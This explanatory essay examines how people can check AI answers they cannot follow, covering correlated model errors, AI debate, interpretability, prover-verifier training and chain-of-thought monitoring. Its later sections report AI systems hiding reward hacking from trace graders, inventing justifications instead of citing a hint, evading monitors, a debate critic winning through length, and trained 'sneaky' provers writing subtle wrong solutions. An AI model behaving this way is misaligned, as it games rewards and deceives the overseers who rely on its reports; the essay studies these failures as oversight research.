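When no one can try the answer out, a reviewer can give the question to other solvers who haven't seen the answer. Suppose three solvers answer a yes/no question, each is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the three solvers always make the same mistakes, their majority answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single solver's.

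Real solvers fall somewhere in between. Suppose one question in ten misleads all three, and on the other questions each solver is independently right eight times out of nine. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but their agreement is now much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

| | Independent errors | One question in ten misleads everyone | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
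| Answer is right if two solvers agree | 94.1% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Answer is right if three solvers agree | 98.5% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, a third solver who agrees with the other two makes the answer very slightly *less* likely to be right, because complete agreement is a little more common on the misleading questions. Adding more solvers could never raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

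Goldman worked out when a second opinion counts. If X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

In the middle column, these probabilities are 0.889 and 0.556, so Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by 1.6. If the errors were independent, it would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Goldman's example of the opposite extreme is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The two probabilities are equal for these followers, so their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are.

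Language models are less independent of one another than separate experts, but more independent than followers of the same guru. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, where two wrong models would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. Two closely related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models did too, so a reviewer who consults several of the most accurate models is especially likely to find that they share mistakes.

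In the Colombian study, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the test, since the ten hardest questions included an ambiguous one and one whose options contained the phrase "thirty percent (10%)". A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

Majority voting did clearly better than the average model, which scored only about 75%, so it would help a reviewer who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help. But the vote fell short of the roughly 98% accuracy expected from 15 such models with independent errors. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so disagreement among the models is a useful warning even when the reviewer can't tell which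 one is right.

Goldman argues that a second opinion is worth having if the second person reaches the answer by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or critically examines the first person's reasons and looks for objections they missed. A conventional calculation or a measurement is therefore a better check on a machine's answer than another language model that learned from much the same text. If the check agrees with the machine, that is evidence for the answer, but it doesn't show how the machine reached it.

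### Counting past successes

A track record is mainly evidence about the system. Suppose a system has handled 300 cases, and people who later learned the right answers found no errors. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This is just under 5%, so at 95% confidence the reviewer can rule out error rates of 1% or more, but not rates just below that. A system that handles 100,000 cases a year could still make almost 1,000 mistakes a year.

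Ruling out an error rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p cases without an error. That is about 3,000 cases for a rate of one in a thousand and about three million for one in a million. If the record contains one error, the reviewer needs 473 cases instead of 300 to rule out a rate of 1%.

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones. Over 300 routine cases, it has a 74% chance of making no errors at all. If one new case in ten is unusual, its error rate rises to

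0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

This is more than twice the limit that the clean record seemed to establish. A real example comes from the Colombian study, whose hardest written question asked which magistrate had written a ruling from 2025. The models' average score for correctness was 0.04 out of 1. Manrique and colleagues think the ruling was too recent to be in the models' training data, and the models had no internet access. A reviewer could not have predicted this failure from a good record on older rulings.

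Each new version of the system needs its own track record, because retraining can change its errors in unexpected ways. Someone also has to find out the right answers for at least a random sample of cases. If people notice only the errors that lead to complaints, the record may look clean because nobody checked the other cases.

Even a reliable record doesn't show which answers are wrong. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong, the reviewer knows only that the answer in front of them has roughly a 1% chance of being wrong, unless something marks it as unusual.

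### Letting two systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a check called debate. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't have answered it decides who wins. Training rewards each system for winning, which should encourage it to expose the other's mistakes. This turns Goldman's observation about unanswered objections into a procedure, but here the systems narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it directly.

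Suppose system A claims a total for a list of 1,048,576 payments, and system B says it is wrong. A must state a total for each half of the list. If A's overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong too. B points to a wrong half, A splits that half in two, and they continue. After 20 splits only one payment is left, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and the judge looks at its receipt. The judge has checked 20 small additions and one receipt instead of a million payments.

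*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree only about how a software library behaves, and then only about which version the company has installed. A person can look up the installed version without understanding the rest of the code.

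Debate provides evidence about a system's answer, but the winning argument doesn't have to be the reasoning that produced the answer. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that even an honest debater may need to argue in a different way. For example, an expert who knows something from long experience may have to construct an explicit argument for a layperson.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

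In the payments example, B could always tell which half was wrong. But in 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which people served as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose mistake was too hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

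They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. The honest debater can therefore tell the judge only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument.

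In this case the honest debater might persuade the judge by explaining that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. Barnes and Christiano found no similar way to persuade the judge in the physics debates. A dishonest debater could repeatedly pick and argue for a plausible claim that would support the false answer and had about a 50% chance of being true. After several rounds the argument probably contained a false claim, but even the dishonest debater didn't know which one it was.

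Long honest arguments are also vulnerable, because a judge's small doubts about each claim add up. Barnes and Christiano published two arguments that had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. If a judge is 96% sure of each of 30 claims and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.96³⁰ ≈ 29%. At 99% per claim, it is 74%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by letting the critic be uncertain. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a smaller claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains or loses points according to how far off his estimate turns out to be.

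Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows the number isn't prime, so he answers that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 75% chance of being true, but makes Alice's overall claim certainly false. Alice picks a range and says that 75% is too low. If she is right, she gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points, and if she is wrong, she loses 0.75. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, her average gain is

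0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

So Alice no longer gains anything by hiding the mistake from both sides. If the number were prime and Alice could show it for each range, she would gain 0.25 every time Bob gave one of her claims a 75% probability, so Bob can't win by doubting everything.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. In their example, the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion would be false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study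 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step could in the worst case leave no confidence in the conclusion. The method may therefore reject the argument even if it is correct. This kind of debate suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, while proof checkers work best on long chains of exact steps.

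The proof needed correcting because the definition of stability made an earlier version of the main theorem wrong. The paper's last three authors found and fixed the error.

### Do debates help actual judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about obscure scientific developments, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was equally likely to be true or false, that share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

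The debate group's improvement is hard to explain by chance, but 57.6% is not a high score on a question with two options. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the margin of error is about ten points. We therefore can't be confident that people did better than a coin toss after a debate, or better than those who heard one adviser. However, the debate group started below 50%, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic.

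Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Debate had mixed results for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Shared errors were again a problem. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

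In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the judge decided whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

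Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps a human reviewer, because a single critique can be easy to check. For example, a person can check in a minute whether a given input makes a program fail. But they tested only tasks with definite right answers, and a critic's objection to a legal opinion may be as hard to judge as the opinion itself.

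Debate can also be used during training, where it affects the system itself as well as the verdict on one answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided its rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the known correct answers.

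This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to at most 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer replies because the judge favoured them, and it won almost every debate whether or not the answer it was attacking was right.

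## Can unreadable reasoning be made understandable?

Laboratory tests, debates and track records let a reviewer judge an answer without following how the machine reached it. Some researchers instead try to make the reasoning itself understandable. They have decoded the computation inside a network, worked out human explanations for results machines found, and trained models to write more readably.

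### A network that adds by turning

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) decodes a small transformer that had learned to add numbers from 0 to 112. Sums wrapped round at 113, so 100 + 20 made 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

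The network wrote no reasoning, and its internal numbers rose and fell in waves as the inputs increased, which didn't look like arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network was turning each input into an angle and adding the angles.

A clock face works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding the angles gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

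The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add angles directly. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 210° and 240°, the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. On the clock, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 are 30° away and score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore repeats the calculation with hands that move at different speeds and adds up the scores. The table shows how this works on the clock if an additional hand moves 150° per hour.

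| Possible answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 or 11 | 8 or 10 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° per hour | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| 150° per hour | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The real network used five speeds. If they counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

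The researchers tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five speeds from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas without changing its accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the account is faithful. The account also shows that the strange procedure is sound, because the identities hold for all angles, including those of sums the network never saw in training.

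A program can check all 12,769 answers in an instant, so nobody needed the decoding to judge them. But the decoding showed that the network developed the turning method between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while it was still failing on unseen sums. Anyone looking only at the answers would have thought it was still just memorising.

Other strange procedures turn out to be unsound. The highlighting method also looked inside a system, and it exposed a shortcut, the photo tag in the horse pictures. Decoding one network also doesn't settle how the next one works. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that small networks can learn different methods for the same sums under different training settings, although it proposes a common algorithm behind them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization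 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method again in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned the sums from pictures.

Progress on large models has been more modest. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and found that its account of its own method was false, but addition is a tiny part of what such a model does. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to decode one mechanism in a network with roughly 227,000 parameters. Large models have billions of parameters and use many more mechanisms at once.

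### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn ideas from a machine without decoding all of it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

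They treated an idea as a direction v in the list of numbers that represents a position inside the network. For each idea, they searched for the v that made

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while still fitting the positions that illustrated the idea. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the entries to zero, which strips out whatever the idea doesn't need. The search covered plans lasting several moves as well as features of a single position.

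The researchers then kept only the ideas that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and that another AI program could learn from examples and use. They turned these ideas into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which the researchers say was the only plan that kept its advantage.

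All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples than before. Their comments suggested they understood the plans, which often went against traditional principles.

This is encouraging, but only four people took part, and the test measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in games. A player could learn that AlphaZero tends to play quiet queen moves in such positions and still not understand why. The researchers also kept only ideas that another program could learn, so they showed that some machine knowledge is teachable, but not how much. And the four players were among the few people likely to pick up a new idea from examples alone.

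### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

Mathematicians usually want an explanation they can write down. In July 2026 they had a result from an AI system that nobody could explain, although anyone could check it.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another using only polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, points that start close together can't land on the same spot. The conjecture said that in this case no two points anywhere can land on the same spot, so the map can be undone.

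Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July, which he had found with Claude Fable. It sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

It is easy to see that (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the coordinates are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

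−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points map to the same point. A longer calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the result with Isabelle, another proof checker.

None of this explains why such a map exists. Terence Tao tried to explain it on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For three polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must vanish. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so it seems very unlikely that all the terms would cancel.

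Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it using as little advanced theory as he could. It starts from multiplying polynomials. Take

(t − 1) × (t² − 5t + 6) = t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6

The cubic on the right equals (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), so we could also get it by multiplying t − 2 by t² − 4t + 3, or t − 3 by t² − 3t + 2. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair it came from, but they can if they know that the pair is very close to the first pair. A slight change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly from 1, 2 and 3, so the linear factor must be the one with the root near 1. Multiplication can therefore be undone near each pair but not overall, which would be impossible if the conjecture were true.

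A linear factor and a quadratic have five coefficients between them, but a cubic has four, so the dimensions do not yet match. Tao imposes one condition that fixes how the two factors are scaled and ensures that they share no root, and another that sets one coefficient of the cubic to 1. This leaves three dimensions on each side. However, the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, and the remaining pairs of factors form a complicated curved set. If the right coefficient is set to 1, a polynomial change of variables turns this set into ordinary space. Tao checked this by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it, so one apparent coincidence remains in place of more than a thousand.

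Tao's construction also produces Alpöge's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable, so it explains the coefficients. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula but leaves the coefficients as an open problem.

Tao's account makes the counterexample understandable, but it doesn't show how Claude Fable found it. The model may have used the same idea, or a quite different one. A reviewer therefore learns very little from Tao's post about how the model will do on its next problem.

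### From 49 pages to half a page

In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in a 49-page paper. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written and said, a few weeks after the release, that he had condensed the argument to half a page.

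Such a short summary presumably relies on theory that specialists already know, so it wouldn't help most readers. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty came from the writing. A reader who gave up on the 49 pages might have thought the argument was beyond human understanding, even though an expert could explain it to colleagues in a few paragraphs.

Other papers have been harder to understand. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine spent two hours on a paper by Claude about a related problem and gave up, saying there was something there but it was too complicated. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from AI. The second version ran to 265 pages and still didn't prove 13 assumptions that a central step depended on.

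Some mathematicians now start with the machine's own explanation. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and the overall picture before trying to fill in the details himself. Tao likewise discussed the Jacobian problem with a chatbot and had it confirm some of his calculations. This is a reasonable way to use an explanation that might be wrong, because working through the details tests it regardless of how reliable the model is. The danger is that a reader will stop at the overall picture and never do that check.

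### Training a model to convince a weaker one

It would save a lot of work if models wrote readably in the first place. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained an OpenAI model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, not readability. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

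The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier would rate highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The verifier in the next round also trained on these solutions, so its training included the tricks that had fooled the previous one.

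The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions:

- V′, if V′ is above 0 and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if V′ is 0 or below

Suppose the helpful prover makes four attempts at the problem of the 15 boxes of pencils, with V′ equal to 3, 1, −1 and −3. The most convincing attempt gives the wrong answer, 170, and the next gives 180. The rewards are −3, 1, −1 and −1, so the persuasive mistake gets the worst reward. In the sneaky role, the prover would get 3, −1, −1 and −1 for the same attempts.

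Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before any of this training, and far more of them were right. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

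The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover ended up weak, with solutions that were hard to read. When the two were the same size, the prover did well on the problems but its solutions were poorly written, perhaps because it could predict the verifier's mistakes.

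The training also made the sneaky prover better at writing convincing wrong solutions. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones were mostly sound, with one subtle flaw. In a pilot study, people judged its solutions less accurately as training went on, although the researchers say the pilot had design flaws.

The problems were simple and had known answers, which the training needs to determine what counts as wrong. The tests with DeepSeek-R1's traces, which were tiring to read, also showed that a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. A readable solution, like Tao's account of the counterexample, doesn't necessarily show what the system did.

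### Approving each step

Process supervision is a more direct way to get good steps. People read a solution and approve or reject each step, and the model learns from those judgments. A reviewer would reject the claim that five boxes of a dozen pencils hold 50, even if the solution ends with the right total.

Kirchner and colleagues cite work by Lightman and others that trained mathematics models in this way, and they describe the human labour as expensive. Another problem is that reviewers can approve only what they can follow, so they would have to reject a strange step that works, such as adding two numbers by turning them into angles, unless someone had explained it to them. They also overlook errors, so a model can learn to write the kind of step they wrongly approve.

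If the graded steps are the model's own reasoning trace, the model may also learn to hide its misbehaviour. This risk leads companies to avoid grading traces.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this happened. Google meant to penalize reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's reasoning trace. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

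*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, the model used words associated with hacking 61% less often, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the traces were hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the trace probably caused the drop in mentions.

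If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Those it did mention fell from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the traces would have thought the problem was shrinking.

An example with invented rewards shows why. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 point, mentioning the hack subtracts 0.6, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average because it succeeds half the time. The penalty reduces the reward for hacking openly to 0.4, which is less than honest work earns, but hacking silently still earns 1. Once the model happens to hack without saying so, training reinforces that more strongly than either alternative.

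### Why readable text can be weak evidence

We can use Google's figures to estimate how much less a clean trace tells a reviewer after such training. Suppose the model hacks on 20% of tasks, and never mentions hacking when it works honestly. At the start of training, the chance that it hacked despite a clean trace is

(0.2 × 0.112) / (0.2 × 0.112 + 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

With the figure from the end of training, 0.364, the risk that remains when a trace looks clean is about 8.3%. That is three times as high as before, although the trace is just as readable.

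*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training can teach a model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its final output, but that these signs can still appear in a trace that no one grades. Google therefore avoids training its models against the programs that monitor their traces, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Grading matters less for a proof because a reader can still check it step by step. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the model reason freely and then having it write a separate proof for the reader. Training could then make the proof as readable as possible and leave the reasoning trace alone.

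Leaving the trace alone doesn't guarantee that it shows the model's real reasons. Exame describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models often invented a justification for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of its violations when it saw only the model's actions, but 51% when it could also read the full trace. OpenAI hasn't published how many cases this covers or why the monitor did worse with the trace, but the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

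In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research argues that messy, jargon-filled traces are a better sign than polished ones, because garbled text suggests little pressure to make the trace look good. He is right that polish proves nothing, but garbling is weak evidence that such pressure was absent, since direct pressure on o3's traces seems to have made them *more* garbled. Some models also write clearly just because they learned from clear human text. A reviewer would learn more by asking the developer whether any grader received the traces during training.

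Even a good answer to that question may become less reassuring. OpenAI has studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning traces, for example when told to avoid certain words. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. They expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

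For now, hiding things in a trace seems to make a model perform worse. According to thezvi's summary of Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its trace when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This makes sense if the model needs its written steps to solve such tasks and can't fully disguise them without losing their benefit. A clean trace is weaker evidence that nothing is hidden on easy tasks, where the model can work out the answer without writing anything useful.

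## Should reasoning that no one can follow be rejected?

Decoding and rewriting make only some machine reasoning understandable, so people will often get answers whose reasoning nobody can follow. They could reject these answers, judge them on other evidence, or rely on the system under certain conditions. A separate claim is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, even when the decision is right.

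### How an idea is found and how it is justified

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone comes to think of a claim, from the context of justification, which is how the evidence supports it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists judge it by experiment. For machines, this suggests the following argument:

1. Whether we should accept a claim depends on the evidence for it, not on how someone came to think of it.
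2. A reasoning trace belongs to how the system came to its answer.
3. So we can ignore the trace and judge the answer by the evidence.

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the usual example. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras with little formal training, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a long list of theorems, mostly without proofs. He credited many of his formulas to a goddess, Namagiri, who he said came to him in dreams. Hardy could try to prove the theorems without assessing the dreams, and many were true and new.

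But some were false. Ramanujan wrote that the coefficient of xⁿ in the series for

1 / (1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …)

is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n))

where cosh z = (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)/2 and sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. The first four coefficients are 2, 4, 8 and 14, and the formula gives 1.98, 4.12, 7.85 and 14.07. It rounds to the right number for every n up to 19. At n = 20 it gives 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true coefficient is 7,336. Hardy later called this one of the most fruitful false statements Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

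Rejecting the letter because of the dreams would have meant losing a great deal of good mathematics. The formula, however, was wrong despite its 19 successes. So the argument works well when people can check the answer. When they can't, the way the answer was found becomes part of the evidence. Once Hardy had confirmed dozens of Ramanujan's results, a new formula from him deserved more belief than the same formula from a stranger. But that record didn't carry over to every subject, and Hardy judged that Ramanujan's early work on prime numbers was definitely wrong. A proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's record in the subject.

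A trace can justify a conclusion as well as help discover it. If the trace contains a valid proof, a reader who ignores the trace also discards the proof.

A bad argument doesn't make its conclusion false, but it can make the conclusion less likely. If a system gives a sound argument for 70% of its true claims and none of its false ones, an unsound argument is 0.3 times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one. An unsound argument would then lower a claim's chance of being true from 50% to 23%. If a system argues equally badly for true and false claims, its bad arguments aren't evidence either way. How well garbled traces indicated error also varied between models. They were a fairly good sign of error for one model but a very weak one for another.

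### Three arguments for rejection

The simplest argument for rejecting such answers is about belief:

1. We should believe a claim only if we have a good reason to.
2. Reasoning that we can't follow gives us no reason.
3. So we shouldn't believe an answer if we have nothing but such reasoning to support it.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to an answer that has passed a laboratory test or a proof checker, or that comes from a system with a good record. It also supports suspending judgment rather than believing that the answer is false. Suspending judgment about a theorem may be harmless, but a doctor who gets an unexplained warning that a patient has a dangerous infection still has to decide whether to treat the patient, and ignoring the warning could be the worse mistake.

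Another argument is that people can't find or correct errors in reasoning they can't follow. When an accountant's spreadsheet gives a wrong total, a colleague can find the faulty cell and see which other totals used it. When an opaque system makes a mistake, its users may know only that something went wrong, and retraining it to fix that case may cause mistakes in others.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described such a case in 2017. New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, after a program called COMPAS rated him high-risk. Rodríguez found that one of the answers entered about him was wrong. But the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he couldn't show how much the wrong answer had raised his score.

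This argument is strong for a system that decides new cases every day, particularly if conditions keep changing, because that is when people most need to know which part has failed. It is much weaker for a single answer that someone has already checked, since there is nothing to repair.

People also argue for rejection because a correct answer doesn't show what else a system is doing. An AI agent asked to fix a program might return code that passes every test but also sends customer data to an outsider. The danger is real, but rejecting unreadable reasoning gives limited protection against it, because a readable trace can leave out the same thing. The danger also depends on what the system can do. A text file containing a proof can't do much harm while a program checks it, but an agent with access to a company's accounts can do a lot. The argument therefore supports restricting what an opaque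 system can access more than it supports rejecting everything the system produces.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use models people can follow. By a "black box" she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Her argument has roughly this form:

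1. Black boxes cause serious problems in high-stakes decisions.
2. Explaining a black box afterwards doesn't solve these problems.
3. A readable model is usually just as accurate.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

One of the problems is data entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

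1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

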